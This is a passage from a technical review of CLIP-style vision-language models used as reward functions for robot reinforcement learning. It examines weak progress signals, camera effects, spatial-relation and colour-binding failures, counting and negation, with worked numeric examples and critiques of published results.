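The score distinguished the beginning from the end in every episode, but in four of the six it did not rise at some point in between. An agent following it would encounter stretches where progress went unrewarded or was penalized.

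Even the perfect result on start-to-finish jumps needs caution, because the penalty makes that test easy. The first frame has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, so it gets the full penalty of 0.30. If the last frame has a similarity of 0.95 to the first, its penalty is 0.285, and the score rises by 0.015 even if the goal prompt contributes nothing. That is fifteen times the required amount. The same applies to the first forward step of each episode. If all six of those steps passed for this reason, the score got only 7 of the other 12 right, little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues don't report the score without the penalty, so readers can't tell how much the goal prompt contributed.

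The caption methods replace the direct comparison with two stages. A small generative vision-language model, with 3 billion parameters, describes the frame in words, and a text encoder then compares the description with the goal. Descriptions were sometimes wrong in a way that matters here: the model called a peg "partially inserted" while it lay on the table. When the goal was a command, such as to open the drawer, the model tended to repeat its wording even for the starting frame. The last prompt offered "No actions completed" as an answer in case of doubt, and the model gave that answer for every frame. (Asking a model outright whether the task is complete is a different method, which a later section covers.)

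Zhang and colleagues conclude that the direct CLIP score discriminates better than captions, but it got only one more step right out of 18. Tossing a coin for each step would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty. The difference in speed is much clearer, with CLIP taking about 5 milliseconds per frame and captions about 2 seconds.

### Why drawers are easier than pegs

Scores rose most clearly for the drawer and the walking robot. An opening drawer changes the cabinet's outline and exposes a new surface, while inserting a peg changes a small patch near the middle of the picture. Zhang and colleagues say the drawer and walking scores rose reliably. That can't be quite right, because those tasks account for three episodes and only two episodes rose throughout. Still, the contrast with the peg and the stacked cubes is plausible.

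The encoder receives very little information about the peg. CLIP's ViT-B/32 shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 2-centimetre peg spans about 7 pixels and fits inside a single patch. At that scale, a 3-millimetre gap is about one pixel wide. The network then turns all 49 patches into a single embedding of 512 numbers, and the gap affects only a small part of one patch.

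Even when the peg fits in one patch, moving it changes the list of numbers that the network computes from that patch's pixels. But contrastive training does little to make the network preserve such a small change in the final embedding. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIP preferred a true caption to one with a single wrong noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", in 87.2% of pairs. But "the peg is fully inserted" and "the peg is partly inserted" name the same objects, so the ability to detect a wrong noun is of little use for telling them apart.

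Zhang and colleagues suggest an encoder with patches 16 pixels wide. This would divide the picture more finely, but the peg would still span 7 pixels if the input stayed 224 pixels wide. Moving the camera closer or using a larger input would add detail, but that may not be enough. Ateş and colleagues used a much larger encoder, an input 448 pixels wide and a bright red cube. Their score for "a robot gripper lifting a red cube between its fingers" stopped improving once the gripper held the cube firmly. As the cube rose further, the score varied mostly with noise that depended on the camera.

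The benchmark also barely tests the last third of any task, including the drawer, because none of its unfinished frames is more than two-thirds complete. A score that separates a drawer at 66% from a fully open one may still fail to separate 95% from 100%, and a trained agent is likely to spend its time in that final part of the task.

### Scores that follow the camera

Zhou and colleagues plotted the similarity score along an expert's movements as it pressed a button from above in Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The score fluctuated heavily and often fell as the arm got closer to the button. Two earlier methods that adapt the encoder to robot tasks, LIV and FuRL, did not remove the problem.

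A second test suggests why. Zhou and colleagues took pictures of five tasks from three camera positions and mapped their embeddings in two dimensions. The pictures grouped by camera position, so a door and a drawer seen from the same side were closer together than two views of the same door. With one fixed camera, this part of the embedding would be the same in every frame and could not mislead the agent by itself. But if swapping a door for a drawer changes the embedding less than moving the camera does, opening the door a little further must change it even less, and small accidental changes, such as the arm passing in front of the handle, can outweigh that change.

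They propose three remedies. The first is to fine-tune the encoder on 500 pictures of Meta-World scenes from many angles. They start with two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one for the scene and one for the view. A third network has to rebuild a picture from the scene embedding of one image and the view embedding of another, which works well only if the scene embedding leaves out the camera angle. After training, they keep only the scene encoder.

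The second remedy, from Zhou and colleagues, splits the task into stages and applies goal-baseline regularisation to each. Besides the line between two sentences, it uses a line between two pictures, one from the start of the stage and one of its goal. At their setting of α = 0.8, any change in the picture's embedding that lies off this line shrinks to a fifth of its size. They prove that the score then rises with progress if position along the line does too, and if the line points closely enough in the direction of the text. This doesn't solve the problem where a small gap hardly moves the embedding along the line.

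The third remedy suppresses weak matches. They record the scores from the first 10,000 steps, when the agent acts at random, and set a threshold θ that 97% of them fall below. The reward is then

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−100(score − θ))).

In the invented peg task with θ = 0.25, this turns a score of 0.20 into 0.007, 0.27 into 0.88 and 0.28 into 0.95. An agent far from the hole now receives almost no reward, which removes the incentive to collect small rewards for irrelevant behaviour. But an agent that hovers at the hole still receives 92% of the reward rate for completion. A threshold taken from random behaviour marks where scores become unusual for that behaviour, which seldom comes near completion.

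Zhou and colleagues tested the combined method on eight tasks, with five training runs each, and report success rates as learning curves rather than exact figures. The method learned faster and reached higher success rates than the earlier similarity-based methods on all eight tasks. It matched an agent trained on Meta-World's hand-written dense reward at pressing a button and closing a window, and outperformed that agent at pushing an object and opening a door.

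Removing the remedies one at a time had different effects. Without the fine-tuned encoder, performance fell consistently. Without the threshold, the door-opening agent learned more slowly and the button-pressing agent's training collapsed. Without the stages or the projection, agents learned more slowly but reached the same final success rate. The fine-tuned encoder also worked in a different simulator with a different robot arm, where agents using the original CLIP encoder did much worse. It is therefore unlikely to have merely memorized how Meta-World looks.

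### What fine-tuning repairs

Zhou and colleagues changed several things at once. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (December 2025) isolates one of them, the fine-tuning objective. It starts every model from the same contrastive encoder, SigLIP2, and trains each on the same 132 expert demonstrations from Meta-World, keeping three tasks out of training: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door.

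The simplest objective, a triplet loss, takes an earlier frame and a later frame from a demonstration together with the task description. Its penalty is

max(0, S_earlier − S_later + 0.3),

where S is a frame's similarity to the description. The penalty disappears only when the later frame scores at least 0.3 higher. In the invented peg task, the frames at 0.27 and 0.28 would incur a penalty of 0.29, so training would push their scores much further apart.

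The first test was to identify which of two moments had the higher true reward, using 10,000 pairs per task from random and mediocre attempts. The second checked whether the score rose over time in expert demonstrations, using a rank correlation that runs from 100 if the score always rises to −100 if it always falls.

| Model | Pairs ordered correctly | Correlation with expert progress |
|---|---|---|
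| SigLIP2 without fine-tuning | 46.85% | −18.46 |
| LIV objective | 52.07% | 33.99 |
| R3M objective | 66.40% | 61.35 |
| Triplet loss | 68.88% | 62.64 |

R3M and LIV are more elaborate objectives from earlier work on robots. The triplet loss clearly beats LIV, but its lead over R3M is small, and on progress that lead is well within the variation between demonstrations. The results are therefore stronger evidence that added complexity doesn't help here than that the triplet loss is preferable.

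Without fine-tuning, the encoder did slightly worse than guessing, and the results depended heavily on the camera. For an opening drawer, the correlation with progress was about −57 from one camera and +20 from another. An agent rewarded through the first camera would tend to receive lower rewards as it opened the drawer. For the button, the average of the three cameras' scores ordered 40.5% of pairs correctly, fewer than any single camera's score did. Averaging cancels errors that differ between views, but not errors they share. The wording may be part of the problem, since the descriptions were commands such as "press the button", and Baumli and colleagues had found that descriptions of the finished state worked better on phone screens.

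Fine-tuning corrected the order of events for the button and the drawer. With the triplet loss and all three cameras, the correlation rose to 95 for the button and 90 for the drawer, but it was only 7 for the door, and no other objective did much better there. The training set included closing a door and closing a drawer, so unfamiliar objects are an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that the door is difficult because the arm has to reach the handle before it can move the door. The same is true of the drawer, however, so the cause remains unclear.

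These results concern the accuracy of the scores, since the researchers did not train agents with them. The objective also teaches the encoder to score later frames higher, which does not necessarily teach it to recognise when a task is complete. A model can learn the order of frames in a demonstration without learning that an insertion has failed if the peg stops 3 millimetres short of its final position.

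### Where the signal for success comes from

Splitting a task into stages gives the agent a nearer goal, but it also requires a way to tell when each stage is over. Ateş and colleagues trained a simulated arm to grasp and lift a cube. With a single prompt for the whole task, the score stayed nearly flat while the gripper was far from the cube, and the agent never succeeded. They then wrote separate prompts for approaching, aligning and grasping, and rewarded the agent only for the current stage. In tests over 1,000 episodes from random starting positions, these agents succeeded 89% of the time. With a small additional network that learned when to switch prompts, the success rate was about 98%.

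A fixed rule and later a network, rather than the similarity score, determined when to switch prompts. The rule used the true distance between gripper and cube, changing prompts at 15 and 4 centimetres. The network learned from this rule and also received exact positions from the simulator. To pass the final check, which was also geometric, the gripper had to be within 2.5 centimetres of the cube, with the cube at least 2 centimetres above the table for two steps in a row. Passing earned a bonus of 1 and ended the episode.

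Zhou and colleagues move the agent to the next stage once the similarity between the current frame and a picture of the stage's goal passes 0.997, with a short waiting period to guard against accidental matches. Comparing two pictures has an advantage over comparing a picture with a sentence: identical pictures score exactly 1, so the designer knows the score of a perfect match. The need for such a high threshold suggests that the embedding changes little between a nearly finished stage and a finished one.

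For the whole task, however, their agents also received a true reward for success, and the similarity score had a weight of only 0.05. Yang and colleagues also gave every agent in their simulated comparison the simulator's success signal, and Zhang and colleagues added their score to hand-written dense rewards. All four groups improved learning with some form of similarity score, but in each case the simulator supplied information about success that the score could not reliably provide.

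## Which object is on which: spatial relations and attribute binding

Many wrong scenes match every word of the goal prompt "the red cube is on the green cube". The green cube can be on top of the red one, the cubes can sit side by side on the table, or the gripper can hold the red cube just above the green one. An encoder that treats the prompt as a bag of words may reward a red cube, a green cube and perhaps a stack, but it scores the reverse stack as highly as the right one. Zhang and colleagues could not have detected this mistake, because the stacking frames they scored came from a successful episode.

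The goal is relational, and it also requires attribute binding, since the encoder has to connect "red" with the upper cube. When the two cubes differ only in colour, these are the same problem, because swapping the colours gives the same picture as swapping the positions.

Binding errors matter only if the agent can exploit them, and an agent can usually move objects but not repaint them. If the table holds only a red cube and a green ball, the encoder can harmlessly confuse them with a green cube and a red ball. But if those two objects are also on the table, an agent told to put the red cube on the green ball could exploit the confusion by putting the green cube on the red ball, since all four objects would be in the picture either way.

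### Stacking blocks with a CLIP reward

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, used the plain dot product of CLIP's image and text embeddings as the reward for three simulated robot-arm tasks: stacking a yellow block on a red one, placing a yellow block to the right of a red one, and pushing a blue puck close to a yellow one. The arm failed at all three. On a double pendulum, which only has to be upright, the same reward worked slightly better than the simulator's own.

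These failures are better evidence than the humanoid's uncrossed arms because Mahmoudieh and colleagues also trained agents on a true reward, computed from the objects' positions, and those agents learned all three tasks. The tasks were therefore learnable, and the failures came from the CLIP reward. But the researchers measured success with the true reward, which is zero for every wrong arrangement, so the results don't show whether the stacking agent built the reverse stack or no stack.

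For the pushing goal, they also plotted the CLIP score over a series of pictures in which the blue object moves toward the yellow one. The score rose as the gap closed, then dropped in the picture where the objects were closest. An agent would therefore score highest by stopping just short of the goal.

Some of the failure may come from the form of the reward, because the plain CLIP score is continuous while the true reward in these three tasks was always 0 or 1. The better reward that Mahmoudieh and colleagues later built, described below, worked best when they converted it to 0 or 1. They did not report the same conversion for the plain score.

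### Choosing a caption and ranking pictures

Tests on photographs show the same weakness without any training of agents. For the WhatsUp benchmark, presented in *What's “up” with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) took 820 photographs in groups of four. The four photographs in a group show the same objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table. For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Guessing gets 25% right. The smaller of two CLIP models got 31.0%, the larger got 26.1%, and people got 100%.

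When Kamath and colleagues recoloured the objects and offered captions with four different colours, the CLIP models chose correctly every time, so the test format did not cause the spatial errors. The training captions are a more likely cause. In LAION-2B, a large collection of web captions used to train some CLIP models, only about 0.2% of captions contain common spatial prepositions. Some of these prepositions are ambiguous, because "left" can mean the viewer's left or the subject's. Others add no information, as in "a house above water".

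However, a reward has a different job from the one WhatsUp tests. WhatsUp fixes the picture and compares captions, whereas a reward fixes the caption and compares pictures. Here are some invented scores:

| Picture | Prompt: "red on green" | Prompt: "green on red" |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube on green cube | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Green cube on red cube | 0.28 | 0.33 |

In a caption test, this encoder chooses "green on red" for both pictures and gets 50%, the same as guessing. As a reward, it is right for both goals, because the correct picture has the higher score in each column. The opposite can also happen. If the 0.28 in the lower row and the 0.31 were swapped, the encoder would pick the right caption for both pictures but give the wrong stack the higher reward when the goal is "red on green".

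Kamath and colleagues found that some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every picture in WhatsUp. A general preference for a caption ruins accuracy on the caption test, but it adds the same amount to every frame's reward, so it doesn't change which frames score higher. Low WhatsUp accuracy therefore suggests that relational rewards may be unreliable, but it doesn't measure how unreliable they are. The block experiments are more direct evidence, but they cover only three goals and an early CLIP model.

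### A proof that one vector is not enough

*Is CLIP ideal?* argues more generally that no encoder can get all such scenes right if it turns each picture and each text into a single unit-length vector and compares them by cosine. The argument is based on four conditions that an ideal encoder should meet.

- **Content.** A picture of a cube matches "cube" better than "ball", and a picture of a cube and a ball matches "cube" better than "lamp". Two pictures of the same object in different colours or places are more alike than pictures of different objects.
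- **Binding.** Giving an object a colour moves its picture closer to the word for that colour. A picture of a red cube and a green ball has a different embedding from a picture of a green cube and a red ball.
- **Spatial relations.** Pictures of the same objects in different arrangements have different embeddings, and pictures that share an arrangement are closer together than pictures that don't.
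- **Negation.** This condition concerns sentences with "not", a subject for the next section.

According to the paper's abstract, no encoder can meet any two of these conditions, but the proofs cover only the pairs that include the content condition.

The first step, called the superposition lemma, finds the embedding of a picture with two objects. Let c be the embedding of a picture of a cube and b that of a picture of a ball. The proof looks for the vector v of length 1 that is as close as possible to both and as far as possible from all other objects. It maximises

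v·c + v·b − (the sum of v·o over every other object o).

Adding and subtracting v·c and v·b turns this into v·(2c + 2b − the sum of all object vectors). If the object vectors sum to about zero, the best v points along c + b. The vector for a picture of both objects is then a blend of the vectors for the two separate pictures.

The second step adds colour. By the content condition, a red cube must stay close to a cube, and by the binding condition it must move toward "red". So the proof writes its embedding as (1 − δ)c + p·r, where r is the embedding of the word "red" and δ is small. The weight p then follows from the requirement that the result has length 1. If "red" is equally related to cubes and balls, p is the same for both objects. A green ball similarly becomes (1 − δ)b + q·g. By the lemma, the picture of a red cube and a green ball points in the direction of

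(1 − δ)(c + b) + p·r + q·g.

A picture of a green cube and a red ball gives the same four terms as a picture of a red cube and a green ball, so the two pictures get the same embedding, which violates the binding condition.

For example, let "cube", "ball", "red" and "green" be four vectors at right angles: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A red cube and a green ball sum to (1, 1, 1, 1), which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) when scaled to length 1. A green cube and a red ball give the same vector. A red cube on a green cube and a green cube on a red cube both sum to (2, 0, 1, 1).

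### Does the proof hold?

The lemma is the weak point. The content condition requires only that a picture of a cube and a ball match "cube" better than "lamp", but the lemma uses the exact vector that maximises the difference.

We can add a fifth coordinate that records the pairing, with a value of 0.1 for a red cube with a green ball and −0.1 for a green cube with a red ball. After scaling to length 1, each picture has a similarity of 0.498 to "cube", instead of 0.5, and still 0 to "lamp", so the content condition holds comfortably. The similarity between the two pictures is now 0.98, and the binding condition requires only that it be less than 1. This toy encoder satisfies both conditions, so the conditions as written are compatible.

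The paper's definition of an encoder is another sign that the contradiction comes from the maximisation. It requires different pictures to have different embeddings, so any such encoder separates the two colour pairings even without the binding condition.

Other steps are too loose for a proof of impossibility. The paper justifies the zero sum by saying that random vectors in many dimensions spread out symmetrically, but a thousand unit vectors at right angles to each other have a sum of length about 32. Repairing this would not by itself separate the two pairings, since the leftover sum is the same for both. The proof also assumes that "red" shifts a cube and a ball in the same direction. A simulation that adds random noise to that shift gives similarities of about 1 between the two pairings, but these could still be below 1, which is all the condition requires.

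The proof for spatial relations has the same fault. It considers three pictures of the same two objects. Picture 1 shares the objects' location in the frame with picture 2 and their relation to each other with picture 3, so its embedding should be similar to both of theirs. The proof gives each picture the vector that best matches its true descriptions and avoids the false ones. Pictures 2 and 3 have opposite sets of true descriptions, so their vectors point in opposite directions, and picture 1's vector can't be similar to both. But the conditions don't require opposite directions. If location used the direction (1, 0) and relation used (0, 1), picture 1 could lie halfway between them.

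The argument still describes the kind of encoder that ordinary captions favour, even though it doesn't rule out a better one.

A reward for a single goal needs much less than the four conditions. Its prompt is one fixed vector, and the right stack only has to score higher than the wrong scenes the agent can reach. Some vector can separate the two stacks unless their embeddings are identical. For example, the embedding of a picture of the right stack scores 1 with that picture and less than 1 with the reverse stack. But the text encoder has to produce a vector that also scores the right stack higher. If it gives "red on green" and "green on red" the same embedding, the two goals have the same reward, which can favour the right stack for at most one of them. A designer who needs only one of the goals could still get a working reward by luck.

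### What the embeddings retain

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP's embeddings preserve which colour belongs to which object. They trained a linear classifier to identify the colour of a given object, such as the cube, in rendered scenes of two simple shapes. On pairings it had not seen in training, the classifier was 96% accurate from image embeddings and 100% accurate from text embeddings.

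Guessing among eight colours would get 12%, which is too low a baseline because a classifier that knew only which two colours were present could guess right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained encoders to recognize colours without connecting them to objects. Classifiers on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Compared with these baselines, the image result is still strong, but the text result is less striking.

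In the same kind of scene, CLIP itself chose the correct caption over one with swapped colours only 58% of the time. Both embeddings contain the pairing, but the cosine between them hardly depends on it. Extending the toy example shows how this happens. Suppose pictures record the pairing in the fifth coordinate and texts record it in a sixth. The dot product only multiplies matching coordinates, so the pairing doesn't affect it, and every combination of picture and text scores 0.99.

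A linear map can move the text embedding's information about which colour belongs to which object into the coordinate that image embeddings use for it. Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a map, a matrix A applied to the text embedding t, and left CLIP unchanged. The score became v·(At), where v is the image embedding, and accuracy on swapped colours rose from 58% to 95%. For colour binding, this result contradicts the prediction in *Is CLIP ideal?* that re-projecting the embeddings could not restore the missing properties. The conflict with the theorem remains even if At does not have length 1, because with a fixed prompt, dividing At by its length scales every frame's reward by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

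The pairing may still occupy only a small part of the image embedding. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested whether 26 image encoders could match a picture of simple shapes to the one picture among several that had the same shapes in the same positions, with all the colours changed. The eight encoders trained on captions, including CLIP, scored between 9% and 14%, while the best encoder, trained on pictures alone, scored 45%. All eight scored 50%, the same as guessing, on telling whether two pictures had the same layout. A trained classifier can amplify a faint signal, but plain similarity can't. Image embeddings also lose the pairing as scenes get crowded. Koishigarina and colleagues found that their classifier's accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

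Relations seem to fare worse than colours on the text side. In October 2026, Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, trained a classifier to read the spatial relation from CLIP's embedding of a caption. They then changed one relation word, such as "on" to "beneath", and checked whether the classifier reported the new relation. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on simple word counts. The scores are accuracies minus the accuracy of guessing:

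| What the classifier reads | Colour changed | Relation changed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's embedding of the whole caption | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| CLIP's internal state at the changed word | 0.917 | 0.930 |

The network encodes the relation at the word but loses most of it when it condenses the caption into one vector. The loss is smaller for a typical goal prompt, which is shorter than these captions, most of which had five sentences. On the edited sentence alone, CLIP's score for relations was 0.487, compared with 0.938 for word counts.

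However, detecting "on" in the prompt doesn't settle which cube goes on top. Garg and Shani tested this by swapping the two objects in 1,280 single-sentence captions, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A classifier told original captions from swapped ones 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They treat this as an upper limit on how much word order CLIP keeps, since part of the accuracy may come from an association between cats and sitting on mats. That seems mistaken, because a classifier can only identify the original caption if it has learned which order is usual. An encoder could therefore preserve the order perfectly and still do badly on this test. For two cubes, neither order is usual. A better test would have the classifier identify which object is on top.

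### When a false detail raises the score

Adding a false detail to a correct description often raises its CLIP score, which shows how strongly nouns dominate the score. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, took short, correct descriptions of photographs and added one false detail to each. For a photograph of a dog with no skateboard under it, "a dog" should score higher than "a dog on a skateboard". CLIP scored the correct short description higher only 34.0% of the time, and only 27.8% when the false detail was a relation, compared with 50% for random guessing.

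Relations probably do worse because the added phrase often names a second object that is in the picture. In one example, the description places elephants away from a log when they are near it. The word "log" raises the score, and "away from" does little to lower it. Part of the effect may also come from length, if CLIP generally gives longer descriptions higher scores.

The test varies the text, but the same imbalance would affect a reward. If matching nouns raise the score more than a wrong relation lowers it, an agent gets most of the available reward for bringing both cubes clearly into view and gains little more from stacking them in the right order.

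### Training fixes

Several groups have retrained CLIP to attend to arrangement. NegCLIP, from the bag-of-words study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, adds captions with swapped words to each training batch as wrong answers. CS-CLIP, from Kargi and colleagues, splits captions into parts and trains the model to prefer a true part, such as "horse near barn", to a false one, such as "horse inside barn". *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (Li, Huang and Tian, 2026) introduces MACCO, which hides the words for attributes and relations and trains the model to fill them in from the picture. MACCO also hides parts of the picture and trains the model to fill them in from the caption, and it uses no such wrong answers.

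| Fix | Test | CLIP | After the fix | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Swapped colours, simple shapes | 58% | 95% | 50% |
| NegCLIP | False relation added | 27.8% | 45.5% | 50% |
| CS-CLIP | False relation added | 27.8% | 79.2% | 50% |
| MACCO | Swapped objects in a relation (ARO) | 58.7% | 73.1% | 50% |
| NegCLIP | WhatsUp | 31.0% | 34.4% | 25% |
| MACCO | WhatsUp and two similar tests | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.7% |

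(The last row is probably an average of three tests, since 41.7% is the average of their guessing rates.)

ARO's false captions are often absurd, like "the grass is eating the horse", so a model can improve by learning which captions are plausible. This could explain the gains on ARO but not on WhatsUp, where every arrangement has its own photograph and learning plausibility doesn't help. It wouldn't help a reward either, because the prompt stays the same throughout training, so its plausibility doesn't help distinguish one frame from another. MACCO may have learned more than plausibility, but its WhatsUp result suggests that little of the gain carries over to left, right, on and under.

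CS-CLIP is more promising, because its largest gain is on relations. When a different language model wrote the false details, CS-CLIP's accuracy on relations was 63.4%, against 21.3% for CLIP, so it did not just learn the patterns of one generator. It also does more than prefer short descriptions, since in 58.2% of cases on the main test it ranked a correct longer description above the short one and the short one above the false one. However, all these results come from matching captions to still pictures.

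Pham and colleagues locate the fault earlier in the network, at the step that condenses a picture into one vector. They argue that this step destroys every link between nouns and adjectives, so they train the links before it. Their method uses each noun phrase, such as "a red couch", to select the matching parts of the picture, and the training objective compares the phrase with those parts alone. The method improves on its starting model in tests with altered captions. But "every link" is too strong, at least for CLIP, because a linear classifier can recover colours from the condensed vector 96% of the time.

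### Keeping the objects separate

*Is CLIP ideal?* proposes a different fix, which avoids the single vector. Before CLIP's networks produce the final embeddings, they compute a vector for each patch of the picture and each word of the text. The method compares every word vector with every patch vector and arranges the cosines in a grid called a dense cosine similarity map, with a row for each word and a column for each patch. The columns show where in the picture a word matches, and the rows preserve the word order.

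Words such as "left of" don't match any particular patch, so the method replaces their rows with fixed random patterns that act as labels. A small network with two convolutional layers then computes a score from the grid alone, without seeing the picture or the text. It trains on about 20,000 examples.

This method scored 63.7% on WhatsUp, compared with 30.5% for the CLIP model it was built on. A version trained on synthetic scenes fell from 62.6% to 48.6% without the fixed patterns. Binding improved less, with the method reaching 39.9% on a four-way test of colours and shapes, where guessing gets 25%.

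*Is CLIP ideal?* also tests two methods that keep the single vectors. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same synthetic data left it at 25.5% on WhatsUp, and training a small network to score pairs of final embeddings gave 25.4%. These failures are consistent with the theorem, but it can't fully explain them, because a flexible scoring network should succeed if the embeddings differ in a usable way. The 20,000 examples may have been too few for the network to find such a difference.

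Mahmoudieh and colleagues had already shown that locating the objects first can produce a working reward. They collected pictures of the arm and blocks in random positions and used CLIP only to find each object. A heatmap showed which pixels contributed most to the match with a phrase such as "red block", and they took the hottest pixel as the block's position. Simple rules then turned positions into captions, so that one block is "on top of" another if their horizontal positions differ by less than a set amount and the first is higher by less than another set amount.

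They trained a new pair of encoders on these pictures and captions, using the same contrastive method as CLIP. The reward was 1 if the goal sentence matched the current frame better than a set of alternative sentences did, and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward did as well as agents trained on the true reward in all three tasks where plain CLIP had failed. The final score still compares one image vector with one text vector. In a small world with a few blocks and a short list of sentences, single vectors can therefore represent "on top of" and "to the right of" well enough to train an agent, provided the training captions depend on how the blocks are arranged.

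The method has drawbacks. The designer must know the names of the objects in advance, and some relations need a second camera, because "in front of" can't be judged from the front. The rules can also be too loose, so a block that the gripper holds just above another one may count as "on top of" it. The true reward in the stacking task also checked only horizontal and vertical distance, so comparing the two rewards would not necessarily have revealed an agent that never let go of the block.

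## Exact counts and goals that say "not"

A reward for "exactly three blocks in the box" has to score a box with three blocks above a box with two or four. Matching nouns doesn't help, because all of those boxes contain blocks. For "no blocks on the table", the reward has to score a bare table above a table with blocks on it. A reward that matches nouns favors the wrong table, because the prompt names the object that should be missing.

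### Why captions teach number weakly

Captions seldom give exact numbers, except for very small ones. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) searched 400 million captioned web images for pictures where the number word in the caption matched the number of objects found by an object detector. The search found over 158,000 pictures for "two" and about 100 for "ten". Above six, people tend to write "a group of" or "many". Many of the numbers in captions are dates, ages, addresses or measurements.

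Even when a caption gives the correct number, the model learns little from it in contrastive training, because "dogs" and "beach" are usually enough to match "three dogs on a beach" to its image in a batch.

The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on pictures with verified counts. They paired each picture with its correct caption and a copy with only the number changed, such as "five dogs" for "three dogs". Their test, CountBench, has 540 pictures of two to ten objects, and the model must choose the correct number word from nine options. Accuracy rose from 31.67% to 75.93%, compared with 11% for random guessing. Fine-tuning on the same pictures without the wrong captions reached only 44.26%, which suggests that ordinary contrastive training makes little use of numbers even when the captions contain them.

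CountBench, like WhatsUp, compares captions for a fixed picture. The researchers also ranked pictures for a fixed prompt, as a reward does, using prompts such as "a photo of six dogs". For numbers above three, the original CLIP often returned pictures with arbitrary numbers of objects, and often returned the same pictures for different numbers. For "nine hearts", it returned a picture with the digit 9 and eleven hearts. The researchers give only examples, not an accuracy rate, because nobody had counted the objects in the pictures they searched.

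### Is the number in the image embedding?

CLIP's weak response to "three" could come from the text embedding, the image embedding or a poor match between the two. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh examined only image embeddings in *Do vision models know that three is three?* (October 2026). They tested whether going from two to three moves the embedding in the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. They used 46 image encoders and 100 pictures of each number in each of the four kinds.

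Within each kind, the researchers paired every picture of a two with a similar picture of a three and subtracted one embedding from the other. If an encoder represents the change consistently, these differences point roughly the same way. They measured this with the cosine between each difference and the average of the others. To compare two kinds, they took the cosine between each difference in one kind and the average difference in the other.

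| Encoder | Same kind of picture | Different kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled pictures, without captions | 0.45 to 0.59 | At most 0.05; 8 of 12 comparisons no better than random pairs |
| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| SigLIP, a later contrastive encoder | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.17 to 0.54 |

Within a kind, every encoder did better than a baseline of random pairs. Across kinds, only 46.9% of all comparisons did.

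This is fairly encouraging for rewards because the blocks look the same throughout training, so the encoder needs a consistent direction only for counts of blocks. However, the goal prompt also has to point in that direction, and the study did not involve text. Captions use the word "three" for all kinds of pictures. If each kind has its own direction, a text encoder that shifts every caption the same way for "three" can match most of those directions only weakly.

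The study's results for number also cover only two versus three, which is probably easier than three versus four because captions with small numbers are more common. The consistent direction may partly reflect how much of the picture the objects cover, since a third dot or sphere covers more of it. This could explain why SigLIP's highest agreement between different kinds is between dots and spheres.

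### Rewarding four blocks as if they were three

Neither counting study trained an agent, so any conclusion about rewards has to be inferred from their recognition tests. In an invented example, the goal is "exactly three blocks in the box", five blocks are available, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The table gives the scores from two flawed encoders.

| Blocks in the box | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
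| Encoder that confuses three with four | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Encoder that prefers more blocks | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

With the first encoder, an agent that fills an empty box may well stop at three blocks, the right number, because a fourth adds nothing to the reward. But an agent that starts with five blocks and has to remove some gets the full reward at four, so it has no reason to remove another.

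With the second encoder, the agent overfills the box. Suppose it takes 10 steps to place each block, so the third is in the box after step 30. Stopping there earns 70 × 0.26 = 18.2 over the remaining steps, while adding the other two blocks earns 10 × 0.26 + 10 × 0.27 + 50 × 0.28 = 19.3. This kind of error seems quite likely, because a fuller box is a clearer picture of "blocks in the box".

The arrangement of the blocks also affects the score. If spreading them out changes the score by 0.02 and adding a block changes it by 0.01, the agent gains more from arranging the blocks than from getting the number right.

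A designer may not need the encoder to count, because an object detector that recognises the blocks could supply the number directly. The researchers who taught CLIP to count relied on such a detector to verify their training pictures. A detector could also check "no blocks on the table", where the right count is zero.

### Why "no blocks" attracts blocks

Captions mostly describe what a picture shows, so a caption with the word "blocks" usually belongs to a picture of blocks, and training moves the text embedding toward such pictures. The word "no" is rarely needed to find the right caption in a batch, so the encoder gets little training in how "no" should counteract that effect.

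Suppose "table" has the embedding (1, 0) and "blocks" has (0, 1), and the encoder ignores "no". The prompt "no blocks on the table" then has the embedding (0.71, 0.71), the same as a picture of a table with blocks on it. That picture scores 1, while a bare table scores 0.71. A reward with counting errors may still lead the agent close to the goal, but this reward is higher when the goal isn't met, so an agent that starts with blocks on the table does best by leaving them there.

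In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) measured the problem using NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples based on photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each picture, they listed objects it contains and absent objects that often appear in similar scenes. They built captions from these lists and had a language model reword them.

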